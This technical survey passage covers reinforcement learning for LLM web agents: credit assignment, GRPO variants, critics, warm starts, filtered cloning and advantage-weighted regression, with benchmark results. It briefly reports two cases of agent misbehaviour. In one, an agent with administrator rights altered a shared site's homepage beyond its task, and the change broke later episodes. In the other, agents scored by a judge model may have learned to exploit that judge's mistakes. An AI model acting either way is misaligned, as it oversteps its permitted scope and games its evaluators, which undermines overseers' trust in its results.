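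Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results. In one episode, the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In another, it goes to the next page of results and fails. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the returns are 0.95 for opening the first item, 0.86 for opening the second and 0 for going to the next page. Their average is 0.60, so the step advantages before any division are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. These rank the actions correctly, but opening the wrong item still gets almost as much credit as opening the right one, because the agent recovered from it.

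Averaged over three runs, GiGPO succeeded on 67.4% of WebShop tasks with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 56.8% for GRPO, and on 75.2% with the larger model, compared with 66.1%. GiGPO's extra calculation took about half a second of each six-minute iteration and required no extra browsing.

This depends on pages repeating exactly. WebShop builds its pages from templates, so they often do. On a live site, an advertisement or a timestamp could make every visit look different. If no page repeats, GiGPO is the same as GRPO. Feng and colleagues suggest matching similar pages instead, but didn't test this.

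Grouping decisions by page can also lead to comparisons between different stages of a task, as *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out. For example, an agent comparing the prices of two products might see the same search page before and after it has looked up the first price. The best next action is different each time.

GiGPO also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that two actions on the same page in two failed episodes get the same step advantage, even if one was sensible and the other useless, because both have a return of zero. Its method, potential-guided policy optimization, therefore also uses the page each action led to. It gives every page a *potential*, the average return over all visits to that page in the group, and credits an action with the potential of the next page minus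 that of the current one.

In the best-sellers example, suppose all eight attempts start on the same page and two succeed, so that page has a potential of 0.25, ignoring discounting. Four attempts open the reports menu, including the two that succeed, so the menu has a potential of 0.5. The click on "REPORTS" therefore receives +0.25 in all four attempts, including the two that later fail. The algorithm rescales these differences within each page's group and gives them more weight on tasks where the agent seldom succeeds. If every attempt fails, all the potentials are zero, so PGPO has no signal to learn from either.

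On WebShop, PGPO reached 75.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 66.5% for GiGPO in the same study. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PGPO reached 79.1% and GiGPO 77.6%. This 1.5-point difference is smaller than the gap between the two studies' results for GiGPO with the larger model, so PGPO's benefit for larger models is uncertain.

### Critics

A critic can assign credit even when no pages repeat. At each point in the episode, it estimates the chance of success, $V(h_t)$. The simplest advantage for an action is the change in that estimate, $V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$, or $r - V(h_T)$ for the last action. If the estimate is 25% before the click on "REPORTS" and 50% after it, the click's advantage is +0.25. If the estimate later drops from 80% to 5% when the agent mistypes the end date, that action's advantage is −0.75.

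These values are only as accurate as the critic, so most systems blend its estimates with the actual outcome, using a setting called $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$, the advantage is the one-step change above. At $\lambda = 1$, without discounting, it is $r - V(h_t)$, and every action in a failed episode gets a negative advantage again. Li and colleagues found that $\lambda = 0.9$ worked well.

Li and colleagues also changed what the critic evaluates. PPO for language models normally treats each token as an action, so a step usually adds one token to the history but sometimes adds a whole web page. They argue that this makes the critic harder to train. Their turn-PPO makes one estimate per turn and applies one advantage to the whole response. On WebShop, it earned an average reward of 0.75 with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.72 for GRPO. With Qwen3-1.7B and no long reasoning, the figures were 0.80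 and 0.78. With long reasoning, GRPO collapsed, while turn-PPO kept training but reached only 0.55.

Feng and colleagues got mixed results from ordinary PPO with a critic. On WebShop, it scored 51.5% with the smaller model, below GRPO's 56.8%, and 68.7% with the larger one, slightly above GRPO's 66.1%. Tuning may explain some of the disagreement. Li and colleagues report that the critic needs a learning rate five to ten times the policy's and that small changes can ruin a run, but Feng and colleagues used the same settings for every algorithm.

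A critic also removes the need for groups of attempts at the same task. PPO can train on a single attempt per task, and Li and colleagues got their best PPO results that way. A failed attempt still produces a signal when the critic expected some chance of success. Critics are therefore convenient for training on stored episodes, which may include only one attempt at a task, and DigiRL uses them this way.

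### Rewards for partial progress

Another remedy is to reward progress before the end of the episode. In *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) found that getting stuck midway accounted for 42% to 49% of failures on WebArena across several models. Their system, MiRA, uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to divide each task into subgoals and check which ones the agent has completed. A second critic learns from successful episodes to predict progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and each action receives a small extra reward in proportion to the progress it makes.

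A progress reward can teach the agent to complete subgoals instead of tasks. In Wang and colleagues' validation data, 79% of the episodes that completed every subgoal succeeded, and only 60% of the successful episodes had completed every subgoal. One classical form of progress reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged, but MiRA departs from it, and Wang and colleagues say the guarantee doesn't apply. They found that giving the progress reward too much weight lowered the success rate.

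At a moderate weight, the progress reward helped considerably. On WebArena-Lite, MiRA raised the success rate of Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 43.0%, while WebRL reached 35.1% with the same model and training budget. Without the progress critic, MiRA levelled off at about 35%, so the progress reward probably accounts for most of the gain. The improvement was largest on GitLab and the shop administration site, where tasks tend to require steps in a fixed order. The map site showed no improvement.

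MiRA's gain is the best evidence that finer credit helps on realistic websites, since the GiGPO, PGPO and turn-PPO results all come from WebShop. But the gain may not carry over to an on-policy agent that learns from success or failure alone, because MiRA trains partly on replayed episodes, uses a different loss from GRPO's, and relies on a much stronger model to check the subgoals.

### Whether to divide by episode length

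M-GRPO's factor of $1/T_i$ gives every episode the same total weight, so each action in a longer episode gets less weight. With equal advantages, an action in a 20-turn success gets a quarter of the weight of an action in a 5-turn success. Yang and colleagues removed the factor from OpenWebRL's loss because, they argue, it weakens the signal from long episodes, and therefore from the harder tasks that need more steps.

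Adding up the terms for all the turns without dividing by the number of turns matches the policy gradient. Another drawback of dividing is that an agent that wanders for 20 turns before failing gets a weaker correction per action than one that fails in 5.

The reason to divide by episode length is to limit the influence of any one episode. Suppose the two successes in the worked example take 7 turns each and the six failures run to a 20-turn limit. With this division, successes and failures have equal total weight. Without it, the failures have almost three times as much, and much of the update makes actions less likely because they came from episodes in which the agent kept repeating itself without progress. The gradient is still correct on average, but a single batch is likely to give a noisier estimate.

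Neither group tested the factor on its own. Wei and colleagues don't discuss it, and Yang and colleagues' experiments on their training method vary the cloned starting model, the filtering of groups and the number of updates per batch. OpenWebRL dropped the factor, and its agent's episodes on Online-Mind2Web still got shorter, from an average of 14.0 steps to 8.9 over 80 iterations. Yang and colleagues kept the average over tokens within each response, which the policy gradient doesn't contain either, so a long, carefully reasoned response has the same total weight as one that contains only a click.

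## Training only on fresh episodes: WebAgent-R1 and OpenWebRL

WebAgent-R1 and OpenWebRL both use GRPO to train on episodes that the current model has just produced. WebAgent-R1 uses HTML from WebArena's self-hosted sites and scores episodes with rules, while OpenWebRL uses screenshots of live websites and scores episodes with a judge. Both also tried skipping behaviour cloning, and their results seem to conflict.

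### One iteration

In each iteration of Yang and colleagues' OpenWebRL, the training software picks tasks from its pool and opens five browsers for each. All five start on the same page but soon diverge. Up to 100 browsers run at once, and the software stops any episode that lasts more than ten minutes. The judge scores the completed episodes. The software keeps collecting episodes until it has 48 groups of five in which the rewards differ within the group, for a total of 240 episodes. It then calculates the advantages, updates the weights in two passes over these episodes, and discards the episodes. The next iteration starts with the updated model and new browsers.

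Running browsers in parallel saves a lot of waiting, but the attempts mustn't interfere with each other. Wei and colleagues give each browser its own cookies, so logging out in one doesn't log the agent out in the others. Separate cookies don't protect the site's own data, though. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent with administrator rights that had to order hardware through a company's catalogue. It added a direct link to the order form on the site's homepage. The link remained after the episode ended, and other agents later failed on the altered page. To avoid such problems, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MAG*, run six copies of WebArena's sites in parallel and restore them before every round.

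Some systems slightly relax the requirement for fresh episodes. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trains a computer-use agent with GRPO and accepts groups of episodes from a policy up to two versions old.

### WebAgent-R1

Wei and colleagues first train the model to imitate the demonstrations that come with WebArena-Lite, then run reinforcement learning on the 647 training tasks, using one machine with eight A100 GPUs. The learning rate is $10^{-6}$, the batch size is 16, and the model samples at a temperature of 1, which leaves its probabilities unchanged. The context holds 16,384 tokens, enough for only a few pages, which is why placeholders replace old pages. The appendix doesn't give the number of attempts per task, so it's hard to estimate how much browsing the results required.

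On the 165 test tasks, cloning raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate from 6.1% to 20.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 33.9%. In numbers of tasks, that is 10, then 33, then 56. (Llama-3.1-8B reached 44.8%, slightly above WebRL's 42.4%, after starting from a checkpoint that WebRL's developers had released.)

The effect of reinforcement learning on the 3B model varied by site. Its success rate rose from 16.7% to 53.3% on GitLab and from 22.9% to 48.6% on the shop administration site, didn't change on the map site, and fell from 42.1% to 26.3% on the forum. The forum has only about 19 test tasks, so the fall is a difference of three tasks and could be chance. MiRA's progress reward also helped most on GitLab and shop administration and not at all on the map, so these differences probably come more from the sites than from either training method.

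Wei and colleagues divide training into three phases, which both models go through. In the first, the reward rises quickly while the agent writes more and takes more turns. In the second, the reward levels off and the number of turns falls. In the third, the reward slowly rises again while the number of turns stays steady. Wei and colleagues interpret the phases as learning basic skills, exploring strategies and settling on one, but we can't confirm from the curves alone that the middle phase involves more exploration than the others.

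WebAgent-R1 also tests cloning with longer reasoning. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was given each demonstrated action with its page and history, and prompted to write out the reasoning behind the action. A model cloned on these explanations produces long reasoning before it acts. In the best-sellers task, its reasoning mentions the table of products on the dashboard and concludes that a monthly ranking is more likely to be under "REPORTS".

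This model started higher, at 24.5%, but reinforcement learning raised it only to 30.3%. Wei and colleagues suggest that its fixed reasoning patterns left less room for exploration. However, the gap between 33.9% and 30.3% is only six tasks, which could easily be due to chance. The result is decent evidence that a better starting model doesn't guarantee a better final agent, but weak evidence that long reasoning does harm.

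### OpenWebRL

Training on live websites is less predictable. OpenWebRL runs each episode in an isolated container, retries pages that fail to load, and records whether the agent or the website caused a failure. After each action, the software compares the page before and after and writes the agent a short message, such as that a click had no visible effect or that a field now contains "New York, NY" instead of the text the agent typed. The model receives only the latest screenshot, but it keeps all these messages and all its earlier reasoning.

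Yang and colleagues drew from WebGym, a collection of about 292,000 tasks. They removed tasks that overlapped with the test benchmarks, tasks on obscure or unstable sites, and near-duplicates, which left about 2,200 for reinforcement learning. To collect demonstrations, they had a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, attempt each of 15,601 tasks four times. They then selected 412 successful episodes from 70 websites, preferring the shortest success on each task.

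The figure of 412 understates the effort behind the warm start, because the larger model produced about 62,000 episodes, more than the roughly 54,000 that reinforcement learning used. Anyone repeating the work could generate far fewer episodes, though they would have fewer successes to choose from.

The small model is Qwen3-VL-4B. After cloning, it trained for 90 iterations with a limit of 15 steps per episode and then for 50 iterations with a limit of 30. Yang and colleagues report about 300 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, or roughly 20 GPU-seconds per episode.

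| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 52.6% | 32.0% | 33.3% | 39.3% |
| After cloning | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% | 52.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, the demonstrator | 66.4% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 62.3% |

The 4B model outperformed the model that supplied its demonstrations, which imitation alone would be unlikely to achieve. Some of its lead may come from the judges. The 4B model was trained on GPT-4.1's judgments, and the benchmarks use GPT-4o and o4-mini, which are also OpenAI models and may make some of the same mistakes. The demonstrator had no such training. Still, the 4B model's 16-point gain over the clone is probably too large and too consistent across the three benchmarks for shared mistakes to explain all of it.

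An 8B model trained the same way, with 912 demonstrations, went from 48.0% to 56.7% and then to 68.7%, almost the same as the 4B model. The websites may limit both models. When Yang and colleagues examined 100 of the 4B agent's failures, they attributed 51 to access problems and other faults in the environment, and 27 to reasoning errors or missed requirements. If that sample is representative, better training could not recover about 16 of the 32 percentage points by which the 4B agent falls short of 100%.

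### Memory and episode length

Yang and colleagues tested several design choices by changing one at a time and retraining. Removing the agent's earlier reasoning from its context lowered performance the most. On Online-Mind2Web, the success rate fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the cloned model's 47.0%. The earlier reasoning contains the agent's plan and what it read on pages it can no longer see, so without it the agent has to plan afresh at every turn. Removing the messages about each action's effect lowered scores by 5 to 8 points on each benchmark. Keeping two screenshots instead of one didn't help overall and increased training time from about 240 to 400 GPU-hours.

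The step limit matters because an episode that runs out of steps scores 0 even if the agent was on the right track.

| Step limit during reinforcement learning | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70.6% | 60.7% | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| 15 | 70.1% | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.1% |
| 30 | 66.7% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 65.1% |
| 15, then 30 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% | 68.4% |

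A limit of 10 steps hurts most on Online-Mind2Web and DeepShop, where the 235B model's episodes average 11.5 and 14.2 steps, compared with 8.0 on WebVoyager. Yang and colleagues think that the shorter limit stabilises early exploration and that the longer one then teaches the agent to handle longer tasks. The evidence for this two-stage schedule is modest. It beats a constant limit of 15 by one task on DeepShop and six on Online-Mind2Web, and some of that lead may come from longer training if the 15-step run stopped at 90 iterations, because the two-stage run continued for another 50.

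To test whether fresh episodes are enough by themselves, Yang and colleagues started from the same clone and repeatedly collected new episodes, kept the successes and trained the model to imitate them. Its success rate on Online-Mind2Web, not counting tasks cut short by technical failures, fell below 30%, while the GRPO agent's rose above 50%. Imitating only the successes is what the policy gradient does without a baseline, so GRPO's use of failures and a baseline probably accounts for much of the difference. The imitation run also did not filter groups, which may have contributed.

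### Discarding groups without a signal

OpenWebRL replaces groups whose rewards are all the same, a method called *dynamic sampling*. The method comes from *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for mathematical problems. As DAPO's model improved, the number of problems it solved on every attempt grew, so fewer groups in each batch affected the update. Replacing the groups that had no effect kept the number of useful groups constant, and the model reached the same performance in fewer updates.

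The same was true of OpenWebRL. Without dynamic sampling, the number of useful groups varied from one iteration to the next, and the training reward and test results were less stable and improved more slowly. Vattikonda and colleagues also found that dropping episodes with zero advantage helped in most of their settings.

These comparisons overstate the method's benefit when they count updates instead of episodes. Each OpenWebRL iteration trains on 48 useful groups, which contain 240 episodes. But its total of 54,000 episodes works out to 600 per iteration if it covers only the 90 iterations, or 386 if it covers both stages of training. OpenWebRL therefore used only 40% to 62% of its episodes, and the run without dynamic sampling did less browsing per iteration.

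The cost rises steeply at the extremes of difficulty. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates how many attempts at one task it takes, on average, to get at least one success and one failure. For a success rate of $p$, the answer is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

Getting at least one success and one failure takes an average of 3 attempts at a success rate of 50%, about 17 at 6%, and 100 at 1%. With a fixed group size, the software usually discards the attempts at a hard task and moves on to an easier one. Yang and colleagues see this as a natural curriculum, because training concentrates on tasks that the agent can solve but not yet reliably. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticises it for limiting training to a narrow band of medium difficulty, and proposes giving hard tasks more attempts.

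Both descriptions are accurate, and which one matters more depends on the agent. An agent that solves half its tasks has plenty to learn from in the middle band, but the band is nearly empty for one that solves almost none. The agent in *MAG* had a success rate of only 6.9% after cloning, and dynamic sampling didn't help it because on most tasks it never succeeded. *RMSWeb* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives rejected groups a fallback training signal so that the browsing isn't wasted.

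### What a warm start does

A model that has never succeeded at a task has nothing to reinforce. If it succeeds with probability $p$, it needs an average of $1/p$ attempts for its first success, or 100 attempts at 1% and 5 at 20%. Cloning before reinforcement learning, called a *warm start*, raises $p$ before the resource-intensive browsing begins.

Qiao, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery*, work out when this produces more useful groups. For groups of $G$ attempts, the chance of getting both outcomes changes with $p$ at the rate

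$$G\left[(1-p)^{G-1} - p^{G-1}\right]$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is below one half, so for an agent that fails most of the time, a small increase in its success rate gives GRPO more groups with both successes and failures to learn from. Above one half, further increases leave fewer such groups because more groups consist entirely of successes.

Yang and colleagues compared four starting points for their 4B model: no cloning, one pass over the 412 demonstrations, three passes over them, and three passes over a set of about 1,900. After reinforcement learning, all three cloned models beat the uncloned one, but the model cloned on 1,900 demonstrations soon stopped improving and finished behind the one given three passes over 412. Yang and colleagues suspect that heavier imitation made the policy less adaptable. Lower-quality demonstrations may also be a reason, since the larger set was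 selected less carefully. They would need 1,900 demonstrations as good as the 412 to separate the effect of heavier imitation from that of quality.

Some evidence supports the idea that cloning can leave too little variety. Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO*, trained a cloned 4B web agent on MiniWoB, a set of short tasks on simple pages. In 18 runs on 11 tasks that the agent had "largely mastered", GRPO produced no clear improvement. The agent solved 49.1% of episodes on these tasks when it always took its most likely action, and 32% to 38% when it sampled its actions.

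They then chose ten tasks on which sampling did better than always taking the most likely action, and GRPO's best run raised the success rate on those tasks from 20.0% to 42.0%. They conclude that reinforcement learning helps only when sampling finds better behaviour than the model's default. That seems too strong as a general rule, because a success rate of 49.1% leaves plenty of room for improvement and the study covers one simple benchmark. But comparing the clone's success rates with and without sampling before training takes little compute, and a lower rate with sampling is a warning sign.

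The source of the demonstrations may also matter, because they seldom cover the pages that a model trained to copy them reaches by its own mistakes. Qiao and colleagues therefore let a student model act and train it to predict the next token that a teacher model would prefer at each point. They tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, with Qwen3-4B as the student and Qwen3-32B as the teacher. With 40 steps of this warm-up and 60 of GRPO, the student succeeded on 96.7% of tasks in the unseen test set. With 40 steps of ordinary cloning instead of the warm-up, it reached 80.3%, below the 86.6% from 100 steps of GRPO alone.

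The size of these gaps is uncertain. In another run, Qiao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO throughout, including the warm-up, and it finished at only 76.5%. On ScienceWorld, a game about scientific experiments, the results were closer, at 68.2% for their method, 61.9% for ordinary cloning and 61.2% for GRPO alone. Their method also needs the teacher's probabilities or choices at every point the student reaches, whereas ordinary cloning can use demonstrations from any source.

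In some settings, a warm start mainly prevents collapse during training. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) reports that search agents reached about the same final accuracy with or without cloning. However, some agents trained without cloning collapsed and began writing garbled commands that the software couldn't run, which never happened to the agents that started with it.

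### Reinforcement learning without cloning

Without prior behavior cloning, WebAgent-R1's model got slightly worse with reinforcement learning, while OpenWebRL's improved steadily. Both runs used GRPO with a reward for success, but the models started at very different levels of performance. Vattikonda and colleagues help connect these results because they trained the same model, Llama-3.1-8B, without behavior cloning on both an easy benchmark and a hard one. The easy benchmark was MiniWoB++, an expanded version of MiniWoB, and the hard one was WorkArena, which consists of office tasks such as filtering lists and ordering equipment.

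| Model and benchmark | Success rate before reinforcement learning | Result without cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B, WebArena-Lite | 6.1% | Slightly lower |
| Vattikonda and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, WorkArena | 8.3% | 8.0% |
| Vattikonda and colleagues: Llama-3.1-8B, MiniWoB++ | 29.5% | 43.5% |
| Yang and colleagues: Qwen3-VL-4B, Online-Mind2Web | 32.0% | Improved, but stayed about 10 points behind the cloned model |

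The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are for new versions of the training tasks. Reinforcement learning failed where the model's initial success rate was below 10% and worked where it was about 30%. WebAgent-R1's cloned model, which started at 20.0%, also improved. But a low initial rate didn't always prevent improvement. On seven WorkArena tasks outside the training set, Llama's success rate rose from 4.2% to 11.5%, although a Qwen model's fell from 10.0% to 7.0%.

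OpenWebRL's results show the same pattern. Without cloning, the agent improved mainly on the easy and medium tasks in Online-Mind2Web and gained only 2.3 points on the hard ones, compared with 22.3 points with cloning. The two agents earned similar rewards on the training tasks by the end, so the difference would not have been visible from training rewards alone.

Badly formed actions partly explain the low starting rates, but a warm start has to produce some successes as well as valid actions. In *MAG*, the untrained 9B model produced a valid action in only 19% of its steps and completed 8.0% of the tasks. Cloning raised the share of valid actions to about 97%, yet the success rate fell to 6.9% because the model learned to declare tasks finished too early. Gan and colleagues then made ten attempts to improve this agent with plain GRPO, including some with extra rewards and easier tasks first,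 and none produced a lasting gain.

Unsuitable settings may also have held back the uncloned models. Vattikonda and colleagues found that the best settings depend on how much cloning comes first. Importance ratios and clipping hurt models with little or no cloning, probably because cautious updates slow learning, but could help models with more cloning. Choosing tasks of intermediate difficulty helped uncloned models but hurt cloned ones. WebAgent-R1 clips its updates and does not select tasks by difficulty, so its uncloned model may have done worse than it could have. OpenWebRL also clips, but its dynamic sampling favours tasks of intermediate difficulty, and its penalty for repeated format errors directly discourages invalid actions.

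### Dividing compute between imitation and reinforcement learning

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide when to stop cloning. To study this, Vattikonda and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate demonstrations from Llama-3.3-70B, saved the smaller model at regular intervals, and started GRPO from each saved copy. Across these starting points, they trained 1,370 configurations with randomly chosen settings and used resampling to estimate which settings worked best.

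They measured compute in exaFLOPs, where one exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. The figure for cloning includes every demonstration the 70B model attempted, even the failures they threw away. On MiniWoB++, cloning alone took about 11 exaFLOPs to reach its best result on new tasks. A run that switched to reinforcement learning early matched this after about 6 exaFLOPs in total, roughly 45% less. Switching early worked better than cloning for longer, but skipping cloning entirely did worse.

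| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | MiniWoB++, new versions of training tasks | MiniWoB++, new tasks | WorkArena, new versions of training tasks | WorkArena, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 36.4% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 43.5% | 43.5% | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Cloning only | 55.2% | 56.7% | 28.4% | 26.4% |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 67.2% | 63.3% | 35.4% | 28.8% |

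The combination was best in every column, though its lead on new WorkArena tasks was close to the margin of error. Fourteen of the 33 WorkArena tasks remained unsolved. Vattikonda and colleagues attribute this to the demonstrator's limits and the scarcity of rewards, which means the cloned model still had no successes to learn from on those tasks.

These results come from well-tuned runs. For the cost comparison, Vattikonda and colleagues averaged the best two of ten reinforcement learning runs, to be comparable with a cloning run from the top 10%. A developer who can afford only one run should expect worse results.

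Measuring compute by arithmetic operations also leaves out the time browsers spend loading pages. This matters little for MiniWoB++, where pages are simple and tasks take two to five steps. On live websites, where episodes can run up to 30 steps, the omission understates the resources reinforcement learning needs relative to cloning, so a developer with limited browser time might reasonably spend longer on cloning.

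## Training on stored episodes: filtered imitation, advantage weighting and DigiRL

OpenWebRL trains on each batch of episodes for a couple of passes and then discards it. The simplest way to get more from past episodes is to store the successful ones and train the model to imitate them, which is called *filtered behaviour cloning*. This method needs no critic, no groups of attempts at the same task, and no record of the probabilities the old policy assigned to its actions. More elaborate methods also store the failures and train a critic to identify which actions to imitate.

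### Imitating only the successes

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the store and $|\mathcal{D}|$ the number of episodes in it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FBC}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}} r(\tau)\sum_{t}\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)$$

Failed episodes contribute nothing to the sum, and on fresh episodes the update equals the policy gradient without a baseline. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) rely on this equivalence in *WebGym* when they describe their filtered cloning as REINFORCE.

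The equivalence holds only for the first update. With many updates on the same store, the policy moves towards the frequencies of actions among the successes. Let $\mu$ be the policy that produced the store, $Q(h,a)$ its chance of success after taking action $a$, and $V(h)$ its chance of success before choosing. By Bayes' rule, the policy ends up at

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid h) = \mu(a\mid h)\,\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

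In the best-sellers example, the agent clicks "REPORTS" in half of its attempts. It succeeds in 40% of those attempts and 10% of the rest, so its overall success rate is 25%. Filtered cloning raises the probability of the click to $0.5 \times 0.4/0.25$, or 80%. More passes over the same stored episodes won't raise it further. If the new policy collects fresh episodes and the two success rates stay the same, a second round of filtered cloning raises it to 94%.

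Filtered imitation ignores failures, so an agent that succeeds 10% of the time learns nothing from nine out of ten episodes. Easy tasks also dominate the stored successes. If the agent tries two tasks equally often and succeeds 90% of the time on one and 10% on the other, nine out of ten stored successes come from the easier task. The method also imitates every action in a successful episode, including any mistakes the agent recovered from.

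In return for discarding failed episodes, filtered imitation gains stable training. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that removing negative examples puts a limit on the objective. Imitation can raise a stored action's probability to at most 1, where its logarithm is 0. When training instead lowers the probability of a failed action, the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so updates can keep damaging the model long after the action has become rare.

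### Filtered cloning on live websites: PAE

*Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses filtered cloning in a loop that needs no human-written tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet generates tasks for a website, often from the site's name alone. The agent, a LLaVA-1.6 model already trained to imitate Claude's episodes, attempts them. Claude then judges each attempt from its last three screenshots and final answer, and the agent learns to imitate the reasoning and actions in the successful attempts. Zhou and colleagues chose filtered cloning for its simplicity, given the 0/1 reward and the difficulty of running thousands of browsers.

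On WebVoyager, the 7-billion-parameter agent's success rate rose from 14.9% to 22.3%, and the 34-billion-parameter agent's rose from 22.2% to 33.0%. Claude also judged these test episodes, so the agents may have learned to exploit its mistakes. But the smaller agent improved by a similar amount, from 18.0% to 24.6%, on a simplified set of WebArena tasks with programmed checks. It also improved from 9.1% to 16.3% on 85 websites it had not trained on.

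A much weaker judge worked almost as well. When Qwen2-VL-7B invented the tasks and judged the attempts, the agent completed 23.1% of the WebArena tasks. Qwen2-VL-7B itself could complete only 7.5% of them, so recognising a success is evidently easier than producing one. Judging single steps was harder. When the agent imitated every step that Claude marked correct, it ended up worse than before, because Claude marked too many wrong steps as correct. PAE doesn't compare filtered cloning with another reinforcement learning algorithm, so its results show that the method works but not whether it is a better choice than the alternatives.

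### A larger set of tasks: WebGym

WebGym, which supplied OpenWebRL's tasks, is also a training system. Bai, Taymanov and colleagues merged ten existing task sets and had GPT-4o write groups of facts to verify for each task. A task's difficulty is its total number of facts. For example, one task asks for an upcoming piano concert in the US or Canada by a Chopin Competition prize winner. It has two facts about eligibility, three about the pianist and four about the concert, so its difficulty is 9. GPT-4o then writes easier tasks from subsets of the groups, provided that at least one group in the subset has three or more facts. The concert task yields five easier tasks. An episode scores 1 only if the judge can verify every fact.

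The training set has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. About 80% of the tasks are easy, with three facts or fewer. The test set has 1,167 tasks, each on a different website, and none of those websites appears in the training set.

WebGym collects episodes quickly by letting each browser proceed without waiting for the others. Simpler systems advance a batch of browsers in step, so the processors sit idle until the slowest page loads. WebGym sends each screenshot to the model as soon as it is ready, and keeps separate queues for opening pages, taking screenshots and carrying out actions so that a burst of one kind of request doesn't delay the others. With 64 CPUs and 24 H100 GPUs, it collected 1,800 episodes in 48.6 minutes, compared with 264 minutes for a synchronised system. With 128 CPUs, it took about 30 minutes.

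Bai and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B by filtered cloning without demonstrations, and its success rate on the test set rose from 26.2% to 42.9%. The choice of tasks and the step limit made a large difference.

| Training tasks and step limits | Best success rate |
|---|---|
| Half the subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 31.0% |
| All subject areas, mostly medium and hard tasks | 34.5% |
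| Easy tasks only | 36.9% |
| Random sample of all tasks | 38.2% |
| Random sample, with limits cut from 15, 30 and 45 steps to 10, 20 and 30 | 42.9% |

These are the highest points of curves measured on the test set, so they are somewhat optimistic, and most come from a single run. Still, it makes sense that shorter limits help, because filtered cloning gives every action in a 40-step success the same weight as one in a 5-step success. Without a tight limit, the agent learns to wander. Bai and colleagues also excluded any step that left the screenshot unchanged, even in a successful episode. Without this rule, the agent trained mostly on medium and hard tasks reached 33.0% instead of 34.5%.

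WebGym's steady gains seem to conflict with OpenWebRL's experiment, in which repeated imitation of fresh successes made a cloned agent worse. The number of tasks may explain the difference, though neither group tested this directly. OpenWebRL had about 2,200 tasks, so its agent practised the same ones many times, while WebGym had far more tasks than training episodes. When WebGym's sampling favoured the smaller pool of harder tasks, its test scores also began to fall after about 36,000 episodes.

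Bai and colleagues describe their training as on-policy, but their settings include a replay buffer that holds the "last 4", presumably the last four rounds of episodes, with a preference for recent ones. They expect a baseline would improve the results, but left it out because training was more stable without negative updates.

### Weighting actions by their advantage

Filtered cloning either keeps or discards each episode. *Advantage-weighted regression* (AWR) instead weights each action according to its advantage. Peng, Kumar and colleagues developed AWR for simulated robots and animated characters (*Advantage-Weighted Regression*, 2019). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) groups the two methods as "reinforcement learning via supervised learning".

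AWR begins with the question of how to improve on the policy $\mu$ that produced the data without moving too far from it. At a history $h$, it looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the average advantage minus a KL penalty:

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\,A(h,a) \;-\; \beta \sum_a \pi(a\mid h)\log\frac{\pi(a\mid h)}{\mu(a\mid h)}$$

Here $A(h,a) = Q(h,a) - V(h)$ is the advantage, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

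$$\pi^*(a\mid h) = \frac{1}{Z(h)}\,\mu(a\mid h)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A(h,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(h)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for $A(h,a)$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta\log Z(h) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$. (Peng and colleagues set a limit on the divergence instead of a penalty, which leads to the same formula.)

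A developer can't simply assign these probabilities to a language model, because $Z(h)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. Instead, AWR adjusts the weights to make $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ small. The only part of that divergence that depends on $\theta$ is $-\sum_a \pi^*(a\mid h)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$. Substituting the formula for $\pi^*$ turns this into an average over actions from $\mu$, which are the actions in the store:

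$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(h,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{A(h,a)}{\beta}\right)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)\right]$$

This is behaviour cloning with a weight on each action. It leaves out $Z(h)$, which affects how much each history counts but not which action probabilities are best for that history.

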